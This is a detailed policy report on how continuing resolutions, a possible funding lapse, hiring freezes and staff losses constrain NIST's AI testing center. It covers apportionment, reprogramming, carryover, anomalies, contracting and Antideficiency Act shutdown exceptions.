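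The law sets no number for this, so a manager has to judge what is necessary now and what can wait. Running a scheduled test of a new model is easy to justify, but paying in October for a whole year of computing time, or giving a university a large award to write new test sets, is much harder, even if the account has enough money. OMB advises agencies to operate "at a minimal level" until they have full-year funding.

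Little money is left for such choices. In FY2025, pay and benefits took 55 percent of the money in the center's wider group of NIST programs. At that share, about $1.1 million of the center's $1.97 million would go to staff, leaving less than $900,000 through December 11 for computing, outside experts, equipment and everything else. A manager can postpone some of those purchases but can't postpone salaries without furloughing staff.

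Section 112 offers some protection against furloughs by allowing OMB to release money for civilian pay faster than the formula would, once an agency has done all it can to cut or delay other administrative expenses. The money still comes out of the same annual rate, so spending it faster in the autumn leaves less for later. Under an earlier CR, agencies needed OMB's written approval in advance, and OMB expected to approve few requests, if any, according to ASMC, a professional society for military budget staff.

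Section 112 is also unlikely to matter to the center. If the center's pay exceeded its proportional share, NIST could cover the difference from elsewhere in the research account without asking OMB for a faster release. The section would matter only if the whole account were short of money for pay.

An agency may also ask OMB for an exception to the formula. OMB grants exceptions only in extraordinary circumstances, and the center would struggle to qualify on any of the grounds. Seasonal programs can get money early, but they need a record of regular and predictable peaks, and AI companies don't release models on a fixed calendar. A program that began late in the previous year can ask for enough money to run for a full year, but the center began in 2023. The remaining ground is protecting human life or federal property, but the agency has to show that it could legally do the work even during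 a shutdown.

### Moving money to the center

NIST's most practical way to expand testing under a CR is to move money to the center from elsewhere in its research account. An extra $1 million by December 11 would raise the center's 72-day share by half, but would be only 0.6 percent of what NIST's own research programs can spend in that period.

NIST may have to notify Congress first. Commerce appropriations acts have for years included a clause, section 505, that requires agencies to notify both appropriations committees 15 days before they reprogram money in certain ways. In the FY2024 act, these included starting a new program and adding more than $500,000 or 10 percent to an existing one, whichever was less. The CR carries over the conditions of the FY2026 act, so a manager would need to check the thresholds in that act. If they haven't changed since FY2024, and the center counts as a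 program of its own, the extra $1 million would require notice. The 15 days would take up a fifth of the current CR. Agencies rarely go ahead if a committee objects.

Moving money in from another account is harder. NIST would need legal authority for the transfer, and OMB would have to approve new releases for both accounts. NIST could not transfer more than OMB had already released to the source account.

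Carryover is more flexible because it comes from earlier laws, and section 104 restricts only the money that section 101 provides. NIST could use carryover to begin work that would be a new start if CR money paid for it, as long as the earlier laws allowed it. The Congressional Research Service's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Reporting on Apportionments* explains that OMB must release carryover again at the start of each fiscal year, so the money is not automatically available on October 1.

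The size of the center's carryover is uncertain. OpenOMB's *Scientific and Technical Research and Services*, a public record of OMB's releases, shows that NIST's research account began FY2026 with $75.8 million in discretionary carryover, slightly less than the $81 million in NIST's budget submission. NIST planned to use about $14 million of its balance for AI that year. If it did, little of the AI money may remain.

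For a manager who expects a shutdown, it also makes sense to pay for necessary work with CR money before December 11 and keep carryover from earlier years in reserve. If funding lapses on December 12, NIST will lose access to any CR money it hasn't yet committed, even though the research account's money normally doesn't expire. It could still use carryover that OMB had released.

NIST has occasionally received money for AI work from other parts of the government. OpenOMB records a transfer of $5.7 million to the research account for a project called "Pioneering AI Safety for a Smarter Future". The money came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to federal computer systems. The transfer was more than half the size of the center's annual allocation, but it drew on a pandemic-era appropriation that was available only through FY2025, so it would be unwise to plan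 on another.

### Exceptions for named activities

Congress can remove most of these limits by writing an anomaly into the CR. Some anomalies raise the annual rate. Others keep the same rate but let an agency spend more of the money early, which helps if a program has a large bill due in the autumn. An anomaly can also waive the new-start rule, as section 140 does.

The current CR has three anomalies for parts of the Commerce Department, but none for NIST. The first lets the Census Bureau spend faster to prepare and test its systems for the 2030 census. The second lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration spend faster to keep a new series of weather satellites on schedule. The third cancels leftover broadband money and provides it again for another year so that the telecommunications agency can keep using it.

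The House Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027 Section-by-Section Summary* describes the July version of the bill, which had no anomalies for Commerce. All three were added later and appear in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A—Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026), dated August 2. So Congress was willing to add help for Commerce programs during the summer, including for technical testing at the Census Bureau, but it added none for the AI center, whose requested increase was public by then.

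The next CR is another opportunity. Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate Appropriations Committee, told reporters in November that it might include some anomalies, according to Trapnell. The White House sent Congress a 12-page list of requests on November 23. *White House Sends Congress 'Anomalies' Requests for Stopgap Funding* (Rosenberg, 2026) describes the main ones, including $5 billion for missile defense, $2 billion for NASA's moon program and $70 million for monitoring biological threats and infectious diseases. It mentions nothing for NIST or AI testing, but it covers only the most notable requests, so the list could include a small item for the center. The White House can also still add to the list, and had already said that more Pentagon requests were coming.

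An anomaly raising the center's funding to an annual rate of $27 million would give it about $8.1 million under a CR from December 12 to March 31, compared with $3 million at the present rate. NIST might also need a waiver of the new-start rule for parts of the expansion, though probably not for testing more models.

A program manager who wants an anomaly has to prepare the case early, because it is usually too late to start once newspapers report that Congress is drafting a CR. OMB asks agencies for proposals at least three months before the fiscal year begins and may want answers within a week. For a CR that expires on December 11, OMB asks again by November 11, and agencies may have only 24 hours to reply.

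### When the CR lasts all year

A short-term CR may delay a funding increase, and a full-year CR blocks it unless Congress adds an anomaly for it. For example, in March 2024 NIST requested a $47.7 million increase for AI, nearly as much as the $51 million that the AI program received in FY2025. After more than five months of short-term CRs, Congress passed a full-year CR in March 2025 that did not include the increase.

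The CR does not account for the whole $47.7 million. The request came from the Biden administration, which had left office by the time Congress made its decision. When Congress passed a regular appropriation for FY2026, NIST's AI funding rose by only $5 million, about a tenth of the earlier request. NIST also left a quarter of its FY2025 AI money uncommitted. A regular FY2025 bill might have provided an increase, but probably a much smaller one, and NIST might not have been able to use all of it that year.

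A full-year CR at least settles the agency's annual total, and the agency must then send OMB a new spending request within 10 days. From March 15, 2025, NIST could plan for the remaining 200 days of the fiscal year.

If Congress chose a full-year CR for FY2027, the center would stay at about $10 million and miss the increase to $27 million. But NIST's own research would stay at $843.9 million, well above both the President's request and the House bill.

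A full-year CR might make a larger center easier to pay for than the House bill would. NIST would have to move only 2 percent of its research money to find the extra $17 million, whereas under the House bill it would have to find that sum while making deep cuts to its laboratories. Under the CR, NIST would presumably still need the committees' agreement to go above $10 million, but it would have enough money for the expansion if the committees and its own leaders wanted it.

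## Hiring and contracting when the budget is late

A CR does not forbid agencies to hire, but many slow or stop hiring until they have a full-year budget, and some make no job offers at all under a CR, according to GovExec's *Agencies Are Struggling to Hire and Spend Money*. NIST's AI center did advertise for a research scientist in December 2025, during both a CR and a government-wide hiring freeze. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* lists the salary as $120,579 to $195,200.

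### Why managers wait

GAO's *Continuing Resolutions* (2009) gives the most detailed account of why agencies leave positions empty during CRs. GAO interviewed budget, program and procurement officials at six agencies, including the FBI, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Bureau of Prisons. All six agencies had left positions empty during CRs, partly because they didn't know how many people the final budget would support.

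A manager can cancel a purchase more easily than a job. Someone who joined the center on July 10 with a salary of about $158,000, the middle of the advertised range, would cost $36,000 by September 30 and $158,000 the next year. So the manager has to guess two years' budgets, and the second will probably be late too.

The cost of existing staff also rises while a CR holds funding flat. FBI officials told GAO that the previous year's rate did not cover annual pay raises, higher benefit costs, or a full year's pay for employees hired partway through that year. The FBI covered these costs by leaving positions vacant.

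Recruiting too early can waste effort. A federal personnel office gives the hiring manager a list of qualified applicants, called a certificate of eligibles, which expires. Officials at the FDA and at the Administration for Children and Families were reluctant to start recruiting under a CR because the list might expire or the money might never come.

Agencies that wait for a final budget before hiring may have too little of the year left to fill the positions. Delays do not always prevent hiring, however. The Veterans Benefits Administration met its hiring goals by the end of each of the four years before GAO's study. But its new claims processors needed up to two years of training, so hiring them late could reduce the agency's output long afterward.

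### Where a late budget delays a hire

A federal hire begins when a manager gets approval to fill a position. Since January 2025, this has usually required an exemption from the hiring freeze. The personnel office posts an announcement, screens the applications and lists the qualified candidates. The manager interviews some of them and chooses one. The agency then makes a conditional offer, runs a background check, confirms the offer and agrees on a start date.

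The center kept its December job announcement open for 26 days, and the other hiring steps take longer. Suppose, for illustration, that a hire takes 100 days, 60 up to the offer and 40 after it, though a security clearance could add months. The start date depends on when full-year funding arrives and which step the agency delays until then.

| Full-year money arrives | Start date if the agency waits to recruit | Start date if it recruits from October 1 but waits to make the offer |
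|---|---|---|
| October 1 | January 9 | January 9 |
| January 23 | May 3 | March 4 |
| April 1 | July 10 | May 11 |

If a CR runs through March 31, an agency that waits until it ends to recruit gets less than three months of work from the new employee before the fiscal year ends. The agency can recover 60 days by completing every hiring step except the offer during the CR. The timing of the center's vacancy would have allowed this, since applications closed 25 days before NIST's full-year appropriation became law on January 23, 2026. But under a CR through March, the chosen candidate would have to wait four months for an offer, and an AI company could easily hire that person in the meantime.

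The FBI took a bigger risk in 2009 by hiring during the CR according to the staffing plan in the President's budget. This avoided a backlog later in the year, but FBI officials told GAO that if Congress had provided less than the President requested, the bureau would probably have had to stop hiring for the rest of the year and cut other spending.

NIST could afford to take a similar risk on the center. Pay and benefits for the 34 new positions in the President's FY2027 request would equal 0.7 percent of what the House bill would give NIST's own research. If the increase never came, NIST could absorb that cost, provided the appropriations committees agreed.

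### Short contracts and the September rush

Agencies under a CR often sign service contracts that last only as long as the CR. In the autumn of 2007, one federal prison signed three contracts with the same optometrist, covering October 1 to November 16, November 19 to December 14, and December 17 to December 21. Prison officials told GAO that without the CRs they would have signed one contract for the year.

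Larger agencies repeat this work thousands of times. The FBI adjusted more than 7,550 purchase orders each time Congress extended a CR. It later began setting aside enough money for a full-year contract at the start of the year, so its finance staff no longer had to prepare a new request for every renewal.

*Budget Issues*, a GAO statement to the Senate (Sager, 2013), reports that the Veterans Health Administration (VHA) estimated the lost productivity from a one-month CR at over $1 million in its medical facilities, plus $140,000 in its central contracting office. Officials multiplied rough guesses of the hours by average salaries, and GAO did not verify the results. The VHA was awarding 20,000 to 30,000 contracts a year, so a small center would lose far less. But each CR creates some work regardless of how many contracts an agency has. The Administration for Children and Families estimated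 that its budget and program offices spent about 80 extra hours per CR on guidance and spending plans.

When the full budget arrives late, agencies whose money expires on September 30 have to hurry to spend it. The Veterans Health Administration committed about 60 percent of its FY2006 budget for one-time maintenance projects in September alone, although CRs were not the only cause. The Bureau of Prisons' main purchasing office told GAO that competition for its contracts suffered when a CR lasted longer than three or four months. GAO's *Budget Issues* (2018), testimony to Congress, adds that agencies may buy less important things because they can get them quickly.

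NIST's research money doesn't expire, so the agency has less reason to rush, but carrying money into the next year doesn't make up for the tests it could have paid for.

Agencies can also avoid the problem by signing contracts later in the year, when they are less likely to be under a CR. According to Sager, a 1994 law allows contracts for recurring services to run for up to a year across two fiscal years. A contract signed in July can therefore run through a CR that autumn and continue until the following June.

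### What this means for buying AI tests

Short contracts work better for computing time than for most of the center's other needs. The center can rent a little more whenever money arrives, although it may pay a higher rate than a customer who commits for a year. If cloud computing counts as a recurring service, which seems likely, a contract running from July to June would remove most of the problem.

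Outside experts' work is harder to buy in installments. A biologist who judges whether a model's answers could help someone make a weapon must be under contract from the model's arrival until the evaluation is finished. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* also mentions guest researcher arrangements, which give the center an alternative to ordinary contracts and federal jobs.

New test data is probably the most exposed of the three to a late budget. A set of expert-written questions may have little use until it is complete, and a fifth of the price may not buy a usable fifth of the set. Private test sets from outside groups are therefore especially useful during a CR.

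### How much delay CRs cause

The GAO publications on civilian agencies overlap, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent studies would. Sager's statement mostly repeats the 2009 study, and the 2018 testimony relies on that study and another about the 2013 shutdown. The main evidence comes from the six agencies in the 2009 study and three programs that GAO studied in 2022.

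Those three programs provided rural rental assistance, grants to predominantly Black colleges, and help with home energy bills. Officials again reported slower hiring and extra paperwork, but all three continued without major disruption. They mostly distribute money, so they are a poor guide to how a CR affects a testing laboratory, which depends on scarce technical staff.

Interviews are good evidence of why officials delay hiring and contracting. An FDA official can explain why the agency postponed hiring inspectors, and GAO can check whether other agencies give the same reason. Officials have a much harder time estimating how many inspections the agency would have done with a budget on October 1. In the 2009 study, no agency tracked the time it spent on CRs, and most could not document higher costs or name specific work they had given up. Officials also have an interest in blaming Congress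 for delays that have several causes.

GAO's January 2026 defense report draws on spending data and a survey of 90 weapons and equipment programs, 74 of which responded. Of those 74, 36 reported effects on their schedules, such as late contracts, and 33 reported little or no effect. GAO chose programs with large budgets or large funding changes, so the share with delays might be lower among other programs.

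In one example from the GAO report, officials at a base in San Antonio said that a maintenance contract estimated at $579,000 rose to $1,445,000 after a CR delayed it. A second quote can be higher for other reasons, including inflation and a tighter schedule. GAO also sought detailed examples from activities likely to have problems.

GAO compared Defense spending in years when the department was under CRs for more than three months with spending in other years. By the end of March, Defense had committed 31 percent of its research and testing money in the long-CR years and 41 percent in the others. By the end of September, the figures were 81 and 84 percent, so most of the delayed spending still happened within the year.

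GAO also ran regressions on 6,820 yearly observations of research budget lines. In years with shorter CRs, the average line had committed about 12 percentage points more of its eventual total by the end of April. But all the lines in the same year share the same CR, and the data covers only about 10 years, so changes in military priorities or in the maturity of programs could explain part of the difference. GAO found no clear effect on the accounts that pay for day-to-day operations, partly because the data for those accounts was less detailed.

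Brien, Letterle and Kantner (2023), in *Measuring the Effects of Federal Budget Dysfunction*, used records of individual Marine Corps purchases from 2016 to 2019 to examine how many purchase requests staff started, how long reviews took and how much each request was worth. The effects appeared mainly in requests for services, while purchases of goods changed less. This matters for the AI center because computing time and expert advice are both services. The study does not rely on officials' memories, but it covers one military service over four years, and the Marine Corps works under stricter CR rules than NIST.

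NIST left 25 percent of its FY2025 AI money uncommitted. If the long CR had affected NIST's AI program as it affected Defense research, it would explain perhaps three of those 25 percentage points. The comparison is loose, since NIST has less reason to catch up by September, but it suggests there was another cause, possibly NIST's rapid loss of staff in 2025.

### How NIST lost more than 700 people

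NIST had roughly 3,400 employees in February 2025 (Fortune, 2025). More than 700 left during 2025, and the workforce was 17 percent smaller by the end of the year, according to *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang, 2026), which uses data from the government's personnel office.

| How people left NIST in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Deferred resignation program | about 80 |
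| Dismissal during probation | 73 |
| Completed layoffs | 0 |
| Other departures (by subtraction) | about 550 |

The deferred resignation program let employees stop working and keep their pay for several months if they agreed to leave. It accounted for about a tenth of NIST's departures, although Zhang notes that the data may not yet include everyone who accepted.

NIST dismissed fewer probationary employees in early 2025 than reporters had expected. In February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all NIST employees on probation, a trial period usually lasting a year or two, were preparing to lose their jobs. Press reports put the expected number as high as 500. In March, Axios (2025) counted 73 dismissals, 42 of them in the offices that run the government's semiconductor program and none among technical staff. Courts later ruled on such dismissals across the government and some agencies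 took people back, so fewer than 73 may have left NIST permanently this way.

The remaining 550 or so are harder to classify. They include people who resigned or retired in the ordinary way and some who accepted early retirement or buyout offers from NIST. Cybersecurity Dive reported that NIST's Computer Security Division, which had 95 federal employees in February 2025, lost more than a fifth of them after the resignation and buyout offers. Some of the 550 would have left anyway, but in a normal year NIST could have replaced more of them.

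The hiring freeze prevented much of that replacement. Zhang found that new employees made up no more than 2 percent of the workforce at the science agencies in 2025. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) reports that the freeze allowed exemptions for reasons including national security and public safety, and that the administration had extended it indefinitely by June 2026. The freeze applied whether or not an agency had a full-year budget.

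CRs are a poor explanation for most of the staff losses. Congress passed CRs almost every year from 1998 to 2024, and the number of federal employees in the physical sciences fell by 8 percent over that period, then by 12 percent in the following year alone. NIST's research funding also stayed flat in FY2025, and rising costs alone would not have forced out a sixth of its staff.

The autumn 2025 shutdown came too late to be the main cause of the staff losses, at least for the Commerce Department as a whole. According to GAO, the department had 48,804 employees in December 2024, 42,959 in June 2025 and 41,606 in January 2026, so about four fifths of the net loss had happened by June. The CR that ended the shutdown temporarily protected staff by canceling layoffs ordered during the shutdown and banning new ones through January.

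Some of NIST's testing continued after it lost staff. Its Information Technology Laboratory had 289 people in January 2026, after losing about 89 in a year, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). The laboratory's work includes checking that commercial encryption products meet federal standards. NIST had cut the backlog for these checks from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months, but its 30 most recent validations had taken an average of 348 days. David Hawes, who manages the program, said it had made this progress despite the departures and that the queue would be much shorter if those employees had stayed.

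### How many people work at the AI center

Little public information is available about the center's headcount. In April 2024, NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named five leaders in addition to the two announced that February, bringing the total to seven, but did not give the number of people who worked for them. The dismissals of March 2025 apparently spared the center's technical staff, although ABC News reported in November 2026 that people had since left the center.

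A rough comparison with Britain suggests that the American center has at most about 33 employees in 2026. The British AI Security Institute had about 100 in May, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British institute's staff at more than three times the American center's. If Transformer used a higher count for the British institute, the American figure would be higher too.

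The center's $10 million budget would support a similar number, about 26 people, if 55 percent of it goes to pay and benefits, as in NIST's wider group of programs, and an average employee earns $158,000 plus a third of that in benefits. A reasonable estimate is therefore around 30. At that size, the reported plan to move three senior officials to the White House would affect a tenth of the staff.

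The 34 positions in the President's request would roughly double the center's staff. Under the 100-day assumption, the center would lose about 17 person-years of work in FY2027 if all of them were approved on April 1 instead of October 1. That is more than half of what its present staff does in a year. An on-time budget would not be enough to fill the positions, because at the 2025 hiring rate all of NIST would add at most about 70 people a year, and the center would need half of them.

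## Deciding what work continues when appropriations lapse

If Congress passes no funding law by the end of December 11, 2026, NIST will have to decide which of its work may continue. Work funded by money that hasn't lapsed is exempt, and its staff are paid on time. Other work may continue only if the law allows it, usually because it protects life or property. This work is called excepted, and its staff aren't paid until the lapse ends. All other work stops. Before the 2025 shutdown, the Commerce Department expected 1,183 of NIST's 3,426 employees to keep working during a lapse, as Friedman (2025) reported in *Shutdown plans*.

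### The law behind a shutdown

The Antideficiency Act forbids federal officials to spend or commit money that Congress hasn't appropriated. It also forbids them to accept unpaid work, except in emergencies involving human life or property. Without the ban on unpaid work, an agency could keep all its staff working and count on Congress to pay them later. The ban applies even to employees who volunteer, so a furloughed researcher may not log in from home to finish an evaluation.

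An agency can suspend or dismiss an official who violates the Antideficiency Act, even by accident. Violating it knowingly and willfully is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $5,000, up to two years in prison, or both. Nobody is known to have gone to prison for it, but agencies must report every violation to the President and Congress, and few managers want to appear in such a report.

Until 1980, agencies mostly kept working through funding gaps. They put off hiring and travel and assumed that Congress would soon supply the money. Attorney General Benjamin Civiletti ended this practice in April 1980 with a legal opinion that an agency without an appropriation could do little more than close down in an orderly way. He warned that the Justice Department would enforce the Antideficiency Act's criminal penalties.

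Civiletti set out the exceptions in a second opinion in January 1981. Work could continue if a law authorized it, expressly or by implication, or if the President needed it to carry out his constitutional duties. Work could also continue in an emergency, meaning that it had a reasonable connection to the safety of life or property and that there was a reasonable likelihood that delay would compromise that safety to some degree.

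Much government work has some connection to safety, and in 1990 Congress narrowed the emergency exception to exclude "ongoing, regular functions of government" unless suspending them would imminently threaten life or property. In an August 1995 memo, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the threat must be near at hand and need an immediate response, and that delay must significantly compromise safety. The 1981 opinion and the 1995 memo are still the main guidance in the Department of Commerce's *Plan for Orderly Shutdown Due to Lapse of Congressional Appropriations* (2023).

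Under that plan, employees learn their status about two business days before a lapse, so they should know by about Thursday if the lapse begins on Saturday, December 12. Furloughed staff would come in on Monday, December 14, for up to four hours to secure files, cancel meetings and record their time. After that they lose access to buildings, networks and laptops. Some jobs take longer, and an earlier version, the Department of Commerce's *Plan for Orderly Shutdown Due to Lapse of Congressional Appropriations* (2021), gave about 24 NIST employees a full day to send furlough notices and contact contractors.

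Four hours is little time for an AI tester to save the results of a long evaluation and stop the charges for the rented computers running it. It is safer not to schedule such a run across a funding deadline.

A different rule applies to contractors, who may keep working on a contract that NIST has already funded if the work needs no daily supervision and no access to government buildings or systems. A biologist who writes test questions at home could probably continue. A contractor who reaches an unreleased model through NIST's network would have to stop, unless the work supported an exempt or excepted activity.

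### Paying for work with other money

Work is exempt if its money comes from outside the current year's annual appropriation. Money in NIST's research account doesn't expire, so whatever NIST didn't commit the previous year can pay for work during a lapse once OMB releases it. OMB approved a release for the account on September 29, 2025, two days before the lapse. According to OpenOMB, the release was based on an assumed $71.95 million in ordinary carryover and $438 million from outside the annual appropriations process.

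These totals overstate what a manager could use for general research. Nearly all of the $438 million was for semiconductor research under the CHIPS Act of 2022. The ordinary carryover turned out to be $75.8 million, but about $16 million of that was for disaster work and old earmarks, according to the account's later release, which OMB approved in April (OMB 2026).

NIST can also continue work that outside customers or other agencies pay for. The National Technical Information Service, a Commerce office funded entirely by fees from other agencies, planned in 2023 to stay open through a short lapse and let each customer decide whether its own project should continue. Similarly, if a Pentagon office were paying the AI center for a test, the center would need to know whether that office still wanted the test and could still pay for it.

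Some departments can postpone a shutdown by spending money left over from earlier years. The Department of Energy (2025) uses these balances first and limits itself to excepted work only after they run out. *DOE can keep running for up to five days before big changes* (Barber, 2025) reports that the department anticipated in its plan no disruption from a lapse of five days or less. The department belongs to the AI center's taskforce, so its staff might still be testing models in the first week of a shutdown while the center's staff are at home.

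In 2025, OMB made it harder for agencies to use unspent balances during a shutdown. In a September email to agencies, OMB (2025) wrote that shutdown plans should not "repurpose" balances or assume that agencies could transfer money between accounts, though it would consider exceptions case by case. Presumably, a program could still spend its own leftover money, but an agency could not use other programs' balances to fund it without an exception. A testing program would therefore generally need its own balance to continue.

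In the email, OMB directed agencies to consider permanent layoffs in programs that had lost their annual funding, had no other source of money and didn't fit the President's priorities. All three conditions had to apply, so managers had another reason to want a funding balance, which gave a program some protection against layoffs as well as furloughs.

It is easy to work out how long a balance would last:

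days of work = balance ÷ annual cost × 365

At $10 million a year, the AI center costs about $27,400 a day. A team of ten would cost about $3.8 million a year, or $10,500 a day, if pay and benefits are $211,000 per person and make up 55 percent of the team's spending.

| Balance | Days for the whole center | Days for a team of ten |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 37 | 95 |
| $5.2 million | 190 | 496 |
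| $14 million | 511 | 1,334 |

Keeping the whole center working through a six-week lapse, about as long as the one in 2025, would cost roughly $1.15 million. Keeping only the team of ten working would cost roughly $440,000. Both sums are small by NIST's standards. The center could cover a long lapse by setting aside about 12 percent of one year's budget, although it would do less testing that year.

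The team would also need a building, a network and someone to process its pay, and the people who provide those things may have no current funding. Under Commerce's plans, support staff can keep working if stopping them would "prevent or significantly damage" work that is still funded.

### NIST's plan for the 2025 shutdown

Commerce's 2025 plan, which includes NIST's, is dated September 29. Previous administrations kept every agency's plan on one White House list, but in 2025 OMB told agencies to post their own, according to Thorn Run Partners' *U.S. Federal Agency Shutdown Contingency Plans* (2025). The place to look for NIST's plans for December 2026 is therefore Commerce's website.

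In 2025, NIST planned to keep 1,183 people, or 34.5 percent of its staff, at work during a lapse in appropriations. In 2023, it had planned to keep 756 of 3,381, or 22.4 percent, and its plan grouped them by the legal basis for keeping them at work.

| Ground for continuing | NIST staff kept, 2023 plan | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Money other than the current year's appropriation | 267 | Semiconductor programs; work that fees or other agencies pay for |
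| A law that expressly allows it | 0 | None |
| A law that implies it | 35 | The director; support for programs that still have money |
| The President's constitutional duties | 41 | US representation in international standards bodies; some national security programs |
| Protection of life and property | 413 | National time service; cybersecurity; the research reactor; repairs to equipment |

Over half of the staff NIST retained were protecting life or property, and many were looking after equipment rather than using it. So retaining a third of its staff in 2025 doesn't mean that NIST continued a third of its testing.

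The 2025 plan was similar. Most research would stop, but the semiconductor offices would continue with CHIPS money, according to Axios' *What the government shutdown means for tech*. On the first morning of the lapse, OMB (2025) released $3.75 billion from NIST's separate CHIPS account, $3 billion of it for the program that subsidizes chip factories.

Semiconductor hiring explains part of the rise in retained staff. In its 2023 plan, NIST expected to hire up to 255 more employees with CHIPS money by the end of FY2024. If it had hired and kept all of them, they would account for 60 percent of the 427 extra people in the 2025 plan. But Axios reports that many CHIPS staff lost their jobs earlier in 2025, so much of the increase probably came from other balances or from a broader view of what counted as excepted.

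The total of 3,426 also looks too high. NIST had roughly 3,400 employees in February 2025 and lost more than 700 over the year, most of whom had probably left by the autumn. If NIST had about 2,900 employees when the lapse began and kept 1,183, the retained share was closer to 41 percent.

By either figure, NIST kept a larger share of its staff than most science agencies. The National Science Foundation and NASA each planned to furlough about 80 percent of theirs, according to Zhang's *Federal Science on Pause Amid Shutdown* (2025). *Chips, Export Control Programs Continue as Government Shutters* (Bloomberg Tax, 2025) puts the figure for Commerce as a whole at 81 percent. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency came closest to NIST's share, with plans to keep 889 of its 2,540 people, or 35 percent (*US Government Shutdown to Slash Federal Cybersecurity Staff*, Infosecurity Magazine,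 2025).

### The money behind the sentence on the AI center

The 2025 plan had one sentence about the AI center. As quoted by Axios, it allowed "certain activities" of the center to continue if they were funded through "means other than annual appropriations", but it didn't specify the activities or the funding source.

The most likely source is the Technology Modernization Fund, which had given NIST $5.7 million for "Pioneering AI Safety for a Smarter Future". OpenOMB shows that during FY2025 NIST expected another $4.3 million from the fund, for a total of $10 million. In April 2026, OMB still listed $5.2 million of the fund's money in NIST's research account.

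This fits the sentence well. The $5.7 million came from a pandemic relief law rather than an annual appropriation. The project's title matches the center's name at the time, the US AI Safety Institute. Money tied to a single project would also explain why only "certain activities" could continue. The match is an inference, because the budget records don't name the center.

If the $5.2 million did belong to the center, it could have paid a team of ten for more than a year. In that case, the restriction on how the money could be used mattered more than the amount. NIST could spend it on the project the fund had approved, but not necessarily on testing a model a company released in October.

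Ordinary carryover is the main alternative. NIST had planned to spend about $14 million of it on AI in FY2026, and Commerce was willing to use balances elsewhere in the same plan. For example, the Census Bureau expected to have enough to keep its data and property secure, according to The Census Project's *Commerce Department Shares Government Shutdown Plans for Census Bureau* (2025). Carryover begins as an annual appropriation, so it fits the sentence poorly if Commerce chose its words carefully. But the department uses the phrase "annual appropriations" loosely. In the 2023 plan, it uses both that phrase and "current year annual appropriations" for the same category of money.

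The other possible funding sources are less likely. The CHIPS money was by far the largest balance, but Congress provided it for semiconductors, and it would be hard to justify spending it to test whether a chatbot can help make a weapon. Another agency could have paid the center through NIST's Working Capital Fund, which handles work for outside customers and which OMB released separately on September 26, 2025 (OMB 2026), but there is no public sign that any agency did.

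### Whether testing a dangerous model protects life or property

A center with no money of its own could still test a model if the work were excepted. Commerce apparently didn't rely on an exception in 2025, since its sentence on the center cites only outside money. But the argument for an exception is stronger than that omission suggests, at least for some tests.

NIST already treats cybersecurity as protection of life and property. The 2023 plan keeps the National Vulnerability Database running so defenders can look up known software flaws. Testing whether a new AI model can exploit such flaws without human help is closely related work. The center also tests for chemical and biological dangers, and NIST wants to expand both kinds of testing in FY2027 (NIST, 2026).

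Suppose a company is about to release a model that could help someone make a pathogen, and a test would persuade the company to add safeguards first. Delaying that test by six weeks could lead to deaths. The release might also be irreversible. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy them and run the model without the company's safeguards.

The center tests models all year, which looks very much like the regular work that Congress excluded in 1990. Calling the testing important doesn't make a threat imminent. If a possible future danger were enough, most government safety research could continue through every shutdown, and the 1990 amendment would have no effect.

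The connection between the test and the harm is also indirect. A research reactor may become dangerous if everyone leaves it, but an AI model is just as dangerous whether or not the center's staff are at work. For a missed test to lead to deaths, the center would have had to find something that the company and outside evaluators missed, and the company would have had to act on it voluntarily, because the center can't block a release. Someone would also have to use the model to cause harm that the resulting safeguards would have prevented. Each step is possible, but the need for all of them makes it hard to show that delay would probably compromise safety to a significant degree.

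Routine testing therefore almost certainly fails the standard, even when it covers biological weapons, but a specific emergency could meet it. Suppose that during a lapse a company tells the center that its unreleased model has produced what looks like a workable recipe for a nerve agent. The company plans to release the model in five days and needs the government's help to judge whether the recipe would work. The threat is near, a delay would matter, and few other people could do the job. The case would be even stronger if attackers were already using a model against hospitals and the center could help show how.

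Commerce's plans allow managers to recall furloughed employees in a case like this. NIST could bring back three or four people for that one evaluation and send them home afterward. They couldn't use spare hours to test another company's model. They could order the computing time they needed, but the supplier wouldn't be paid until Congress appropriated the money.

Guarding the center's own material is easier to justify during a lapse. The center holds private test questions about dangerous biology and has access to unreleased models, and a thief could do real damage with either. Commerce's plans keep staff at work on computer security, and they could reasonably add someone from the center to check its systems from time to time, without doing any testing.

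A manager who wants to continue more work than this might do better with the exception for the President's constitutional duties. In 2023, Commerce used it for 41 people at NIST, including some in national security programs. The department has since stretched it. It had planned to continue its investigations of imports with unexpired money, but in 2025 it justified them on national security grounds instead, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump to Keep Tariff Probes Running Through Government Shutdown* (2025). The center calls many of its tests national security evaluations and chairs a taskforce on the subject, so Commerce could justify continuing the tests in the same way.

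It would be a stretch to claim that the President can't do his job without voluntary tests by a standards agency, since the tests, unlike import investigations, don't lead to decisions that he makes himself. Officials who approved the tests could face penalties under the Antideficiency Act if they were wrong. They would want written advice from Commerce's lawyers, and probably OMB's agreement, before the lapse began.

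### Whether the 2025 plan still applies

Commerce's September 2025 plan is the best available guide to a lapse on December 12, because the department does not appear to have published a newer one as of early December 2026. Commerce reviews its plans at least every two years, so the next review isn't due until September 2027, although OMB can ask for one sooner. In 2025, OMB wanted updated plans by August 1.

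Its sentence on the AI center is useful only if the center still has money from outside annual appropriations. The $5.2 million from the Technology Modernization Fund was available in April, but NIST has had eight months to spend it. The current CR extended the fund (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*), so another award is legally possible, though very unlikely to arrive this week.

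The one person at the center whom Commerce can't furlough is its acting director, Arvind Raman. He is also the director of NIST, a Senate-confirmed position, and Senate-confirmed officials keep working during a lapse. He could be at work on December 14 without any staff to run tests. Before then, the center's managers need to ask NIST's budget office how much carryover belongs to the center, whether OMB has released it for FY2027, and which tests it can lawfully pay for.

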